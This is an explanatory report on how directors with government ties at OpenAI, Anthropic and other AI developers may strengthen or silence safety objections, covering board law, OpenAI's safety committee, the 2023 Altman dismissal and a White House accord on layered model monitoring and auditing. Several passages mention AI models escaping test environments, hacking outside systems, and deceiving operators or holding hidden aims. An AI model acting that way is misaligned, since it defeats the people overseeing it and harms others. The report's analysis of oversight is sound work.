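# Government-affiliated directors on AI developers' boards and their effect on safety dissent

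## What a board can do about safety, and who with government ties sits on one

A board of directors holds final authority over a company. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and answers to whoever can elect it. Several developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have given seats on their boards, or on bodies that oversee those boards, to people with close ties to government. They include a retired general who ran the US National Security Agency (NSA), a former White House official and a technical adviser who still works for a federal agency. The term "government-affiliated director" covers any board member who is a state appointee, a serving official or adviser, a former senior official, or a national-security specialist close to government.

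Directors with government ties may make safety dissent by others easier or harder. "Safety dissent" here means an objection by a director or employee that a decision is too dangerous. AI companies do not publish their boards' votes or minutes. Outsiders can usually learn who holds a seat and what powers go with it, but rarely who objected to what.

### What directors owe, and to whom

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic, like most large American firms, fall under Delaware corporation law, which has the board direct the company's business as a body. Directors can bind the company by majority vote at a valid meeting, but no director acting alone can give orders to staff or stop a product. Executives run the company day to day.

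Each director owes the company and its stockholders a duty of care, to make decisions with adequate information, and a duty of loyalty, to put the company's interests before the director's own. Delaware courts have held that loyalty includes a duty of oversight, which requires directors to set up and monitor a system that reports the company's central risks to them. In an ordinary company, these duties give a director who is worried about safety a strong case for acting when an accident would also hurt the company through lawsuits, lost customers or regulatory action. The director has a weaker case when the company would keep the profit and outsiders would bear the harm.

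A public benefit corporation changes this in part. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and a public purpose written into its charter. A director can therefore argue for a costly delay on public-safety grounds without first showing that it will be profitable. But the public cannot enforce this balance, because only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue over it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this corporate form permits directors to weigh public interests but does not make them directly accountable to anyone except stockholders. Anthropic created the trust to supply the missing accountability. The trust holds special shares that let it elect directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company.

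OpenAI has two boards, whose members have different duties. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace any of them at any time. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees safety practices at both. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says the SSC's only duty is to the mission, so its members may not consider stockholders' financial interests when they make safety decisions. Most Foundation directors also sit on the Group's board, where they must consider those interests, so the same person may have to judge the same model release by two legal standards.

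An independent director is one who is not an executive and has no material financial tie to the company. OpenAI lists Paul Nakasone, a retired general, among its independent directors, which is correct by that definition. The label does not indicate how close a director is to a government, even one that is a customer or regulator of the company.

### How a committee learns about a risk

Boards hand technical subjects to committees, small groups of directors who study a matter and either decide it or advise the full board. Most directors have other jobs and learn about a model largely from papers that executives write or approve. Delaware law protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from officers, employees or outside experts. It also lets any director inspect the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the role, so a lone sceptic can ask for documents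 that the majority has not requested.

**Example: a test result on its way to the board**

A testing team finds that a new model can escape its test environment, and recommends a month's delay. The team's manager cuts the finding to one paragraph, and the product group adds a partial fix. The executive who briefs the committee then presents the risk as resolved. A committee that hears only this briefing will not learn that anyone disagreed. It might find out if it questioned the testers without executives present, read their original write-up, or heard from an outside auditor.

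The example is invented, but reporting on OpenAI describes warnings that stalled at a similar point. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times investigation which found that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu does not report whether any warnings reached a director.

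### Five routes for an objection

A director can vote against a decision and ask for the minutes to record the dissent. Under Delaware law, directors who have their dissent from an unlawful dividend recorded in the minutes can escape liability for it. In other situations, a recorded dissent mainly helps to show that the director did their job. It seldom changes the result, because the majority decides, and it doesn't warn anyone outside a company that keeps its minutes private.

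Directors can object in committee without voting. They can ask for another test, a second opinion or more time, and the chair must then satisfy or overrule them. This is easy for a director to do and can still slow a release, particularly where the committee has formal powers. The SSC has such powers. Inside Philanthropy reports that it reviews OpenAI's models and can require fixes or delays before release. Outsiders will rarely see objections made in committee, so a lack of public reports is poor evidence that a committee never objects.

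A director who resigns in protest gives up a vote and access to information to draw attention to the dispute. How much attention it gets depends on whether the company is listed. Under US securities rules, a listed company must disclose within four business days that a director has resigned over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, and must publish any letter the director wrote about it. A private company can announce the same departure without giving the reason. Both leading laboratories have been preparing to list, which would make resignations in protest much harder to hide. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, mentions a possible OpenAI listing in 2027. Basu describes a leaked Anthropic prospectus and a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident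 safety decisions".

Staff know more than directors about how a model behaves, but they normally report to managers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel for employees whose work concerns catastrophic risk. Developers must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, though they need not share a report with an officer or director it accuses. The Act also forbids retaliation, but it does not require the board to act on the reports.

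Employees who warn the public about safety have tended to resign as well. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control" (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). Directors have less freedom to speak because they have a duty to keep the company's business confidential, but they can still state general views. Paul Christiano, the director in Raj's headline, did so within a day of joining the Foundation's board.

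Each of these routes carries a risk for the person who takes it, and the size of the risk depends on who controls that person's position. Executives can dismiss an employee but not a director. Whoever elects the director can choose someone else, and at OpenAI Group the Foundation has that power.

### Four kinds of government tie

Government-affiliated directors differ mainly in what they still owe to the state and what the state can still do to them.

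A state appointee is a director whom a government puts on the board, by law or through rights attached to shares, and can usually remove. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists such a director. The main example in AI is at a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the company that created TikTok.

A serving official or adviser who sits on a board has duties to both the government and the organisation. US criminal law (section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code) bars federal employees from taking part in official matters that affect the finances of an organisation on whose board they sit. They usually comply by recusing themselves from such matters. The law restricts their government work but not what they may do as directors. Christiano is an example, and the OpenAI Foundation attached a note about recusal to the announcement of his appointment.

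Former officials no longer take instructions from government but remain under several restrictions, listed in the table below. Nakasone is a former official, as is Chris Liddell, an Anthropic director who was a deputy chief of staff in the first Trump White House.

An outside national-security specialist may hold no public office and have no formal duty to the state except secrecy, if they have had a security clearance. Their tie to government consists of access, reputation and the prospect of future appointments. Anthropic describes Richard Fontaine, who runs a Washington defence think tank, as such a specialist. He sits on the company's trust, not its board. Fontaine has also worked in government, which shows how easily this category overlaps with the previous one.

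| US rule | Whom it binds | Duration | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 207(a)(1) | All former executive-branch employees | Permanent | Contacting the government for someone else, with intent to influence it, on a specific contract, case or similar matter that they personally worked on |
| 18 U.S.C. 207(a)(2) | The same people | Two years | The same contacts, on matters under their official responsibility in their last year |
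| 18 U.S.C. 207(c) | Senior officials, including generals and admirals | One year | Contacting their former department for someone else to seek official action |
| 18 U.S.C. 207(d) | The most senior officials, such as cabinet secretaries | Two years | The same, extended to top officials in every department |
| Section 1045 of the 2018 defence authorisation act | Officers who retired with three or four stars, and civilian equivalents | Two years | Lobbying on Defense Department matters, including preparation behind the scenes |
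| 41 U.S.C. 2104 | Officials who had certain roles in a contract worth more than $10 million | One year | Taking pay from that contractor, including as a director |
| Classified-information agreement | Anyone who has held a clearance | No expiry | Disclosing classified information to people without clearance and a need to know |

Most of these rules limit what a former official can do for a company in Washington. Section 207 allows them to advise the company privately on how to approach an agency. The rules in the table neither forbid nor require a director to tell colleagues that a model is too dangerous to release.

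Secrecy is the exception, because it can limit what directors tell each other. Suppose a director knows from classified reporting that a foreign intelligence service has the means to steal the company's models. The director can argue for tighter security and a later release, but may not tell colleagues without clearance why. Those colleagues must then either take the warning on trust or give it less weight than an argument they can check. This problem follows from the secrecy rules, but no public source documents such an exchange at an AI company.

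### Who holds a seat

OpenAI's list from June 2026 names eight Foundation directors: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and Altman. In July, as Dina reported, the company added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. Christiano joined in September. Anthropic's most recent full list, from May 2026 or earlier, has seven names: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi, Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings, Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Three people on these boards meet the definition of a government-affiliated director.

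| Company (date of information) | Director | Kind of tie | Government role | Seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (September 2026) | Paul Nakasone | Former official | Director of the NSA and head of US Cyber Command | OpenAI's board and the SSC since June 2024; now on both the Foundation and Group boards |
| OpenAI (September 2026) | Paul Christiano | Serving adviser | Senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department | Foundation board and SSC since September 2026; observer without a vote on the Group board |
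| Anthropic (May 2026) | Chris Liddell | Former official | White House deputy chief of staff | Board |

Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, according to Inside Philanthropy, and NBC New York's *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* reported at the time that he would also join the SSC. Anthropic's trust has a larger share of members with a background in public service than its board does. In July 2026, Anthropic named Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to the trust, where he joined Fontaine, Neil Buddy Shah and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court. Trustees choose and advise directors but do not vote on the company's decisions.

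The table covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, but other developers have also appointed directors with government ties. Alphabet, Google's parent, appointed Roger Ferguson, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, in 2016. Microsoft appointed Penny Pritzker, a former commerce secretary, in 2017, and Meta appointed Robert Kimmitt, a former deputy Treasury secretary, in 2020. Any of the three may have left by late 2026. It is unclear whether xAI, now part of SpaceX, or the French developer Mistral has any such directors.

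### Officials on the payroll

Companies also hire former officials as executives and advisers, and news coverage can make these posts look like board seats. Dan Driscoll is a recent example. Axios' *Army Secretary Dan Driscoll resigns from post* (2026) reported his departure from the US Army's top civilian job on 31 August. On 2 November, OpenAI announced that he would become its Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization, a new role. Rai's *Why OpenAI has hired ex-US Army secretary Dan Driscoll for 'security' role* says he will advise leadership and outside partners on using AI in national security, identify where military needs and new capabilities overlap, and explain to OpenAI's teams what security institutions require. Rai does not list reviewing model releases among his tasks.

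Driscoll has no vote on either OpenAI board, no director's right to inspect records and no say in who runs the company. If he thought a military deployment was unsafe, he could only object internally, resign or speak out, like any other employee. The one-year rule on contacts with a former department should also restrict his dealings with the Pentagon on OpenAI's behalf until the second half of 2027.

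He is not the first such hire. DefenseScoop's *Former AFRL CIO, director of digital capabilities joins OpenAI* (2025) reported that OpenAI had hired Alexis Bonnell, former chief information officer of the Air Force Research Laboratory. Such hires are evidence that a company wants government business and understands how to get it. They may affect how staff feel about objecting to that business, but they do not change the board's membership or powers.

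### The White House Accord and its board committee

Until September 2026, AI companies largely decided for themselves how their boards oversaw safety. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new official term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang) and xAI (Elon Musk). Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

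The Accord sets out four layers of control. First, a company monitors its models during training and deployment. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and third, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. The fourth layer is an "independent committee of the board of directors", according to the text reproduced in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. This committee oversees the work, receives reports from the control teams and the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes any problems they find.

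The auditor's direct line to the committee is the most useful part for safety dissent. In the invented example above, an outside evaluator who reported straight to directors could have told them about the escape even after managers had softened the finding. The text is less helpful to an individual employee, since the reports it describes come from teams and auditors. It also gives the committee the job of seeing that problems are fixed, but no express power to hold back a model. OpenAI's SSC already has that power, but it is a committee of the Foundation's board, not the Group's. The Accord does not settle whether a committee in that position would count.

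The commitment is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Business Standard notes that it creates no statutory obligation and no common government-appointed auditor, so its implementation depends on the companies. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could still act against a company that breaks a public promise. It also criticizes the commitment for not specifying who decides whether controls are "robust" or what penalties might follow, which leaves the executive branch wide discretion. That discretion would matter to a committee with government-affiliated members, who might be asked to certify controls to an administration they had served or still advised.

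The quoted text's only condition on who may sit on the committee is the word "independent", which it does not define. It does not require technical expertise, and it neither excludes serving advisers or former officials nor reserves a place for them. If companies read the word in its usual corporate sense, a committee made up entirely of retired generals would qualify, and so would one with no members who had ever worked for a government.

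## Why a government tie might silence objections or strengthen them

Management scholars have argued since the 1970s about what a company gains and loses when it appoints directors with government ties, though few considered safety. Much of the evidence comes from Chinese listed companies and concerns executive pay, loan guarantees and deals with large shareholders, so applying it to the release of an AI model is an inference.

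### Why companies want these directors

Most of this work starts from resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* in 1978. They took their idea of power from the sociologist Richard Emerson, who argued that A has power over B to the extent that A controls something B values and cannot get elsewhere. Two parties can have power over each other. For example, a government may regulate an AI developer and be one of its largest customers, while the developer has models the government cannot build itself.

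Managers in this theory want the company to survive and to keep their freedom of action, so they look for the least restrictive way to handle whoever they depend on. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, rank the options by how much they constrain the company. It can find another supplier, grow larger, join an association, form an alliance, give the other party a board seat or merge with it. Hillman, Withers and Collins (2009), in a separate review, also count boards among the main ways to reduce dependence. A company can't merge with a government or easily replace it, so giving it a board seat is more attractive than giving one to a supplier.

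Davis and Cobb describe the board seat as "trading sovereignty for support". A company that relies on government contracts might invite former senators or cabinet members onto its board because they bring contacts and make it look legitimate. It also hopes they will come to care whether it survives. In a 2005 study of American boards, management scholar Amy Hillman found more former politicians in heavily regulated industries, where companies have more to gain from knowing how officials think.

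The trade could strengthen dissent or weaken it. A company that needs a director's support will find it hard to ignore that director. But someone who joined to help the company in Washington has a reason not to embarrass it there. The theory better explains why the company invites the director than what the director does afterwards. Davis and Cobb add that its early evidence was mostly industry-level correlations, which can mislead about individual companies.

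### How a tie could strengthen an objection

An independent director usually has a main career elsewhere, and that career can be a source of power. Fu's doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Corporate Independent Directors in Emerging Markets* (2016), develops this argument for Chinese listed companies, where one large shareholder often controls who joins the board. Directors with no outside backing depend on that shareholder, while those with government connections have a powerful third party behind them and risk less by objecting. Fu also argues that connected directors have a motive to use this power. The Chinese state created independent directors to protect small shareholders, so an official who objects to a suspicious deal is doing what the government wants. Chinese voting records supported the prediction that connected directors would dissent more.

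The argument about power could apply fairly directly to an AI company. A retired general with a pension and other offers can lose a board seat without much hardship, while the chief executive would have to explain the departure to government customers. The argument about motive depends on what the government wants. A connected director who asks for a delay has officials' support if they want developers to slow down, but the connection gives the director a reason to keep quiet if they want models quickly.

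Fu's theory also holds that pay can limit dissent by politically connected directors, because majority shareholders set directors' pay and a well-paid director has more to lose by annoying them. In the Chinese data, higher pay weakened the link between political connections and dissent. A former official who relies on board fees may therefore be less independent of the company than their career suggests.

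Qin, Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern in executive pay, rather than in board votes. In Chinese listed companies from 2009 to 2018, independent directors with political connections reduced excessive pay for chief executives, which the researchers attributed to the directors' stronger negotiating position. Directors in that position might also be able to make a chief executive delay a model's release. But a model's safety is harder to judge than pay, which any director can understand from a few figures.

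Expertise could help with that difficulty. A director who has run a cyber agency can judge whether a test environment would contain a capable model, and knows what to ask when an executive says a leak is fixed. Such a director relies less on the briefing paper. Colleagues may also find it harder to dismiss an objection as nervousness when it comes from someone who has approved dangerous operations. But experience of defending networks doesn't equip a director to judge whether a model has hidden aims or gives dangerous medical advice.

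Former officials also know which agency could act on a problem and whom to approach there. This knowledge can matter even if they never contact the agency, because executives who expect an agency to hear about a risk have more reason to deal with it first. Rules on confidentiality, recusal and contacts with former departments limit how directors can use what they know. It is most useful where the law already requires a company to report incidents, because the director can then press for a prompt and complete report without breaking a confidence.

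### How a tie could weaken one

Directors who have spent a career in government may keep its priorities. *The Cost of Political Connections*, by David Thesmar and co-authors, found that chief executives with a background in politics kept weak plants open, and opened new ones, before local elections. The extra jobs helped politicians seeking re-election, at the companies' expense and with nothing in return. At an AI company, the political aim might be to stay ahead of a foreign rival or to put a model into military use quickly. A director who shares that aim will count a delay as a loss to the country as well as to the company, and may sincerely believe that delaying is the more dangerous choice.

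Other evidence suggests that loyalty to the state can make directors more attentive. Zhu and Yoshikawa (2015) studied government officials on Chinese boards and asked how strongly they identified with the company and with the government. In companies the state did not own, officials who identified with both supervised managers more closely. In state-owned companies, identifying with both discouraged supervision. The state does not own OpenAI or Anthropic, so a director's attachment to government could increase scrutiny there. If the state became a large shareholder, the same attachment might reduce it. However, supervising managers on behalf of investors is a different task from protecting the public.

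A company's need for official goodwill may restrain dissent more than loyalty does. Suppose a defence ministry is about to choose between two developers, and a former ministry official on one developer's board doubts that its model is reliable enough for the work. A recorded objection could reach the ministry through an auditor or a later investigation, and officials would give it more weight because it came from a former colleague. That would make it more damaging to the company, so other directors may press the former official to raise the matter quietly or after the contract is awarded.

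Secrecy can keep a director from giving the reasons for a warning, and it can also help someone overrule a warning. A director might suggest that classified intelligence about a rival makes an early release necessary, and colleagues without clearance could not check the claim. No such claim at an AI developer is on public record. Companies can reduce the risk by asking an outside evaluator to examine the parts of the argument that don't depend on secrets.

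A prominent official on a board can also silence other directors. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Social hierarchy effect of political strategy*, argue that directors informally rank one another by what the company needs most. When it needs the government, a director with political office ranks high, and others hesitate to contradict them. The study concerns board chairs in China, who take part in daily management and largely control the board's business, so opposing a proposal there often means opposing the chair. Independent directors were less likely to dissent under a chair who held a political position, especially in regulated industries. The effect was weaker when some independent directors were themselves high-ranking.

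The findings of Fu and of Chen and colleagues can both be true. Fu studied objections by directors who had connections themselves, while Chen and colleagues studied objections by directors facing a politically connected chair. A tie could make the director who has it more willing to object and the rest of the board less willing. The effect on safety would then depend on whether that director shares the others' concerns. Neither of OpenAI's two government-affiliated directors chairs the Foundation's board, which should reduce the deference Chen and colleagues describe. It might persist on security questions, where other directors have reason to think that a former intelligence chief knows the most.

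### Security and safety as different aims

Security means protecting a model and its developer from people who want to steal, sabotage or misuse it. Safety covers harm from the model, whether or not anyone intends it. The two overlap a good deal. A model that breaks out of a test environment and attacks another company's systems is a failure of both, and stolen models can end up with users who remove every safeguard.

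Security and safety are different aims, since a perfectly guarded model can still deceive its own operators. They conflict when a measure that keeps attackers out also keeps critics out. A security specialist will want few people to have access to an unreleased model, while a safety researcher may want more outside testers to examine it and may want the company to publish the faults they find. If a foreign competitor is close behind, national security can also become an argument for deploying a model sooner, even when unexplained behaviour in testing is a reason to wait.

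Governments have moved towards the language of security. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. That June the US Commerce Department renamed its own safety institute, which Christiano advises, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both bodies continued to test models for dangerous capabilities. But directors who learned about AI risk in government may find it natural to ask first who could attack a system. If the executives who prepare a committee's papers do the same, the committee will spend less time on harms that involve no attacker. An employee who reports a concern about such a harm could then find that the committee doesn't regard it as its business, even though nobody has told the employee to keep quiet.

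### Appointments and votes may matter more

All of these arguments assume that the tie makes a substantial difference. A sceptic could reply that directors answer to whoever appointed them and that a minority of objectors is outvoted regardless of its members' earlier careers. Ma and Khanna (2013) give this view some support in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*. They found that Chinese directors dissented more after the chair who had appointed them left the board, and they attribute the change to the end of a social relationship. A former minister whom a chief executive recruited and befriended might feel as obliged to that executive as a former banker would.

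Independent directors can also be outvoted. Fu notes that Chinese companies need to give them only a third of the seats, so a proposal can pass even if they all oppose it. Fu uses the economist Jean Tirole's distinction between active monitoring, which prevents bad behaviour, and passive monitoring, which only informs outsiders about a company's condition. An outvoted dissent is passive monitoring, and in China it still reaches investors because listed companies must disclose it. A private AI developer can record it in the minutes without disclosing it.

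Political connections might even help the people who already control a company. Sun, Hu and Hillman (2016) argue in *The dark side of board political capital* that a politically connected board can enable large shareholders to take more of a company's wealth for themselves. If the same is true of safety, connected directors would help controllers who want to move fast do so, and would help cautious controllers resist outside pressure.

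This sceptical view explains much about final decisions, but not everything that happens before them. Directors who lack the votes can still ask for a test, and colleagues may grant it to avoid a dispute with someone whose support they need. Fu's results also suggest that ties and control interact. Among connected directors, the discouraging effect of higher pay was stronger where the largest shareholder owned more of the company. A tie probably matters most on a board that no single person or group fully controls.

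### A worked example

**Illustration: when a director objects**

Imagine a director deciding whether to oppose a release. Let p be the chance that objecting changes the decision, v the value the director places on avoiding the harm, r the gain to the director's reputation and c the personal cost. The director objects when

p × v + r > c

The numbers are invented and have no natural unit. They show only how the parts fit together.

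| Situation | p | v | r | c | p × v + r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director without a government tie | 0.1 | 50 | 1 | 5 | 6 | Objects |
| Tie raises the personal cost | 0.1 | 50 | 1 | 8 | 6 | Stays silent |
| Tie raises the cost and doubles the director's influence | 0.2 | 50 | 1 | 8 | 11 | Objects |
| The same, but the director also regards delay as harmful to the country | 0.2 | 30 | 1 | 8 | 7 | Stays silent |

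Objecting is worthwhile only if the director's influence, p, is at least (c − r) / v. This threshold is 0.08 for the director without a tie and 0.14 when c rises to 8, so a former official must be more persuasive than a director without a tie to be equally willing to object. If secrecy prevents directors from explaining a warning and colleagues therefore give it half the usual weight, p falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the director in the third row also stays silent.

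How much a director loses by objecting also depends on the form of the objection. A director might lose 8 by voting against a release but only 2 by asking for two more weeks of testing. The director in the second row would not vote no but would still ask for the tests, since 6 is less than 8 but more than 2. Here the tie changes the form of the objection, and someone who counted only votes would wrongly conclude that the tie had silenced it.

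Researchers disagree about how much dissent helps or harms a director's career, even within one country. Jiang, Wan and a co-author found that Chinese directors who dissented later gained more board seats, whereas Ma and Khanna found that dissenters were more likely to leave the market for directors altogether. A former official might escape both effects by returning to government, where a reputation for caution could help or hurt depending on who was in office.

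A director can't object to a problem they don't know about. *Network Centrality and Dissent Voting by Directors on Boards* distinguishes directors' ability to process information from their motivation to act, and the formula covers only motivation. Let q be the chance that the director learns of the problem in time. For a director who would object, the chance of changing the decision is then q × p, which is 5 per cent if q = 0.5 and p = 0.1. Suppose the company replaces this person with a former general who has twice the influence, so p rises to 0.2, but engineers are reluctant to take their doubts to someone they associate with military customers, so q drops to 0.2. The chance falls to 4 per cent despite the new director's greater influence.

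### Predictions that records could test

Each argument can be checked against board records or what happens to a company's products. Votes are the easiest record to count, but they don't show disputes that directors settle beforehand. Ma and Khanna expect Chinese boards to work harder at settling such disputes because the law requires companies to disclose dissent. If a board records few objections, its directors may be timid, or managers may have given way early. Minutes help distinguish these explanations if they record the discussion.

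| Argument | What should happen if it is right | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Outside standing protects the director | Directors with ties oppose management more often than colleagues voting on the same proposal, and the gap narrows as their board pay rises | Votes by named directors |
| Security expertise improves scrutiny | Their objections concern security more than other subjects, and more often lead to a test or a change | Minutes and later versions of the proposal |
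| Access to authorities speeds up action | Companies with such directors report serious incidents to regulators sooner | Dates of discovery and notification |
| Loyalty to state aims discourages dissent | They object less when a decision serves a current government priority, and as often as others when it does not | Votes sorted by subject |
| The company fears losing official goodwill | Objections become rarer before a contract award and recover afterwards | Votes and minutes set against contract dates |
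| Secrecy weakens a warning | Warnings that rely on classified reasons succeed less often, except among colleagues who all have clearance | Minutes, including classified ones |
| Colleagues defer | Other directors object more after a connected chair leaves | Votes before and after the departure |
| Security displaces safety | Committees spend more time on theft and attack, and accidents without an attacker do not decline | Agendas and incident records |
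| Appointment and voting control decide the matter | The effect of a tie disappears among directors with the same appointer and the same share of votes | Votes matched to appointment records |

A simple comparison of companies with and without former officials on their boards would not settle any of these. A developer that expects trouble with regulators may appoint a former official for that reason, so its poor record would precede the appointment. Executives can also choose the former officials least likely to object. Better tests would compare the same board before and after a former official joins or leaves for reasons unrelated to the company's safety record, or compare directors who faced an identical proposal.

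AI developers could make some of these tests possible without publishing their minutes. A company could report how many times its safety committee asked for more testing, how many release dates moved as a result, and whether the committee heard from the testers without executives present.

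## OpenAI: a retired NSA director and a serving government adviser on the safety committee

OpenAI's directors have publicly overruled its chief executive once, when they dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. He returned to the job five days later. No former official sat on the board at the time. Paul Nakasone joined the board in June 2024 and Paul Christiano in September 2026. Both took seats on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which OpenAI created after Altman's return.

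### The vote to remove Sam Altman

In 2023 a single nonprofit board controlled all of OpenAI. Its six members were Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever and the outsiders voted to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman from the board. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board".

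Four of the board's six votes were legally enough to remove Altman, but more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many also had money at stake in a planned share sale that would have valued the company at about $86 billion. Sutskever signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the vote. The board then agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair.

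Those involved disagree about whether this was safety dissent. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so directors could not tell how well those processes worked. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new board, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. The two accounts are compatible, because directors who stop believing the chief executive can no longer oversee safety, even if no particular product has alarmed them.

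Neither Toner nor McCauley had held senior public office. But Toner's centre advises policymakers on security, and McCauley had a post at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works largely for the US government. Both would fit a generous definition of "national-security specialist close to government". These ties did not stop them from voting as they did, though nothing suggests that the ties were the reason for their votes.

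### Hurd and Summers

OpenAI had appointed a government-affiliated director before the crisis. Will Hurd, a former CIA officer and Republican congressman from Texas, joined the board in May 2021 and left in mid-2023 to run for president. Two other directors, Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, had left earlier that year. On the previous board of nine, Altman's opponents would have needed five votes. Hurd's departure alone did not change the number of votes needed, because four is a majority of either six or seven. He might have changed the discussion, but there is no public record of him objecting to anything while he was a director.

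The settlement that restored Altman also put Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, on the board. He resigned in November 2025 over his published correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Summers never sat on the SSC, and his views on particular model releases are not public.

### From an advisory committee to one that can stop a release

By the spring of 2024, most of the objections came from staff. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control future AI systems, resigned in mid-May. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That week Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to promise in writing never to criticize the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI withdrew the threat and released most of them from the promise.

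The board formed the SSC on 28 May. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: Taylor as chair, D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five senior staff joined them, including the heads of security and alignment science. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. No former security official had a vote on the committee yet, but OpenAI said from the start that it would consult two: Rob Joyce, who had led cybersecurity at the NSA, and John Carlin, who had run the Justice Department's national security division.

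An employee who thought Altman was taking too much risk would have had to persuade a committee that Altman helped to lead. That changed in September 2024, after the review. Peters reported in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* that the SSC would become an independent committee of the board, with authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Altman, whose decisions the committee reviewed, was no longer a member.

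The committee also lost its staff members. Company leaders now brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, but the people who run the tests are no longer members, so disagreements among them are less likely to reach the directors.

### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave two state governments a say in these arrangements. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the plan. Each agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI. The table combines the main safety commitments from the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025).

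| Commitment | What it means for an objection |
|---|---|
| The SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit Foundation | The company's own board cannot dissolve it or choose its members |
| The SSC can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when a model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds | Members need not prove that anyone broke a rule |
| A contract gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security | Management should need the committee's agreement |
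| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission | Nobody has to show that a delay would pay for itself |
| The SSC's chair has no seat on the company's board but may attend all its meetings and see its papers | The chair can check what executives tell the committee against what they tell the company's directors |
| Within a year, at least one more Foundation director has no seat on the company's board | The chair is not the only director free of a second role |
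| The Foundation gives advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority | OpenAI cannot quietly weaken the committee |

Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). However, OpenAI could no longer withdraw those powers on its own. Disputes over the California memorandum go to a San Francisco court, and neither party can end the agreement alone. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told Route Fifty that the deal envisages a "pretty active role" for the committee (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

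The mission-only rule resolves much of the conflict for directors who sit on both boards, because it holds them to the same standard in both roles on safety and security matters. Directors must still decide which matters count. A decision to withhold a dangerous model clearly does, but one director might see a sales contract or a launch date as commercial while another sees it as a safety question. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI has not described how it makes this distinction or published the contract behind the approval right.

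The contract's wording could decide the outcome if the committee's four members split two against two. A tie would block a release that needs their approval but allow one that goes ahead unless they act to stop it. California's memorandum contains both an approval right and a power to halt, and outsiders cannot tell which governs an ordinary release.

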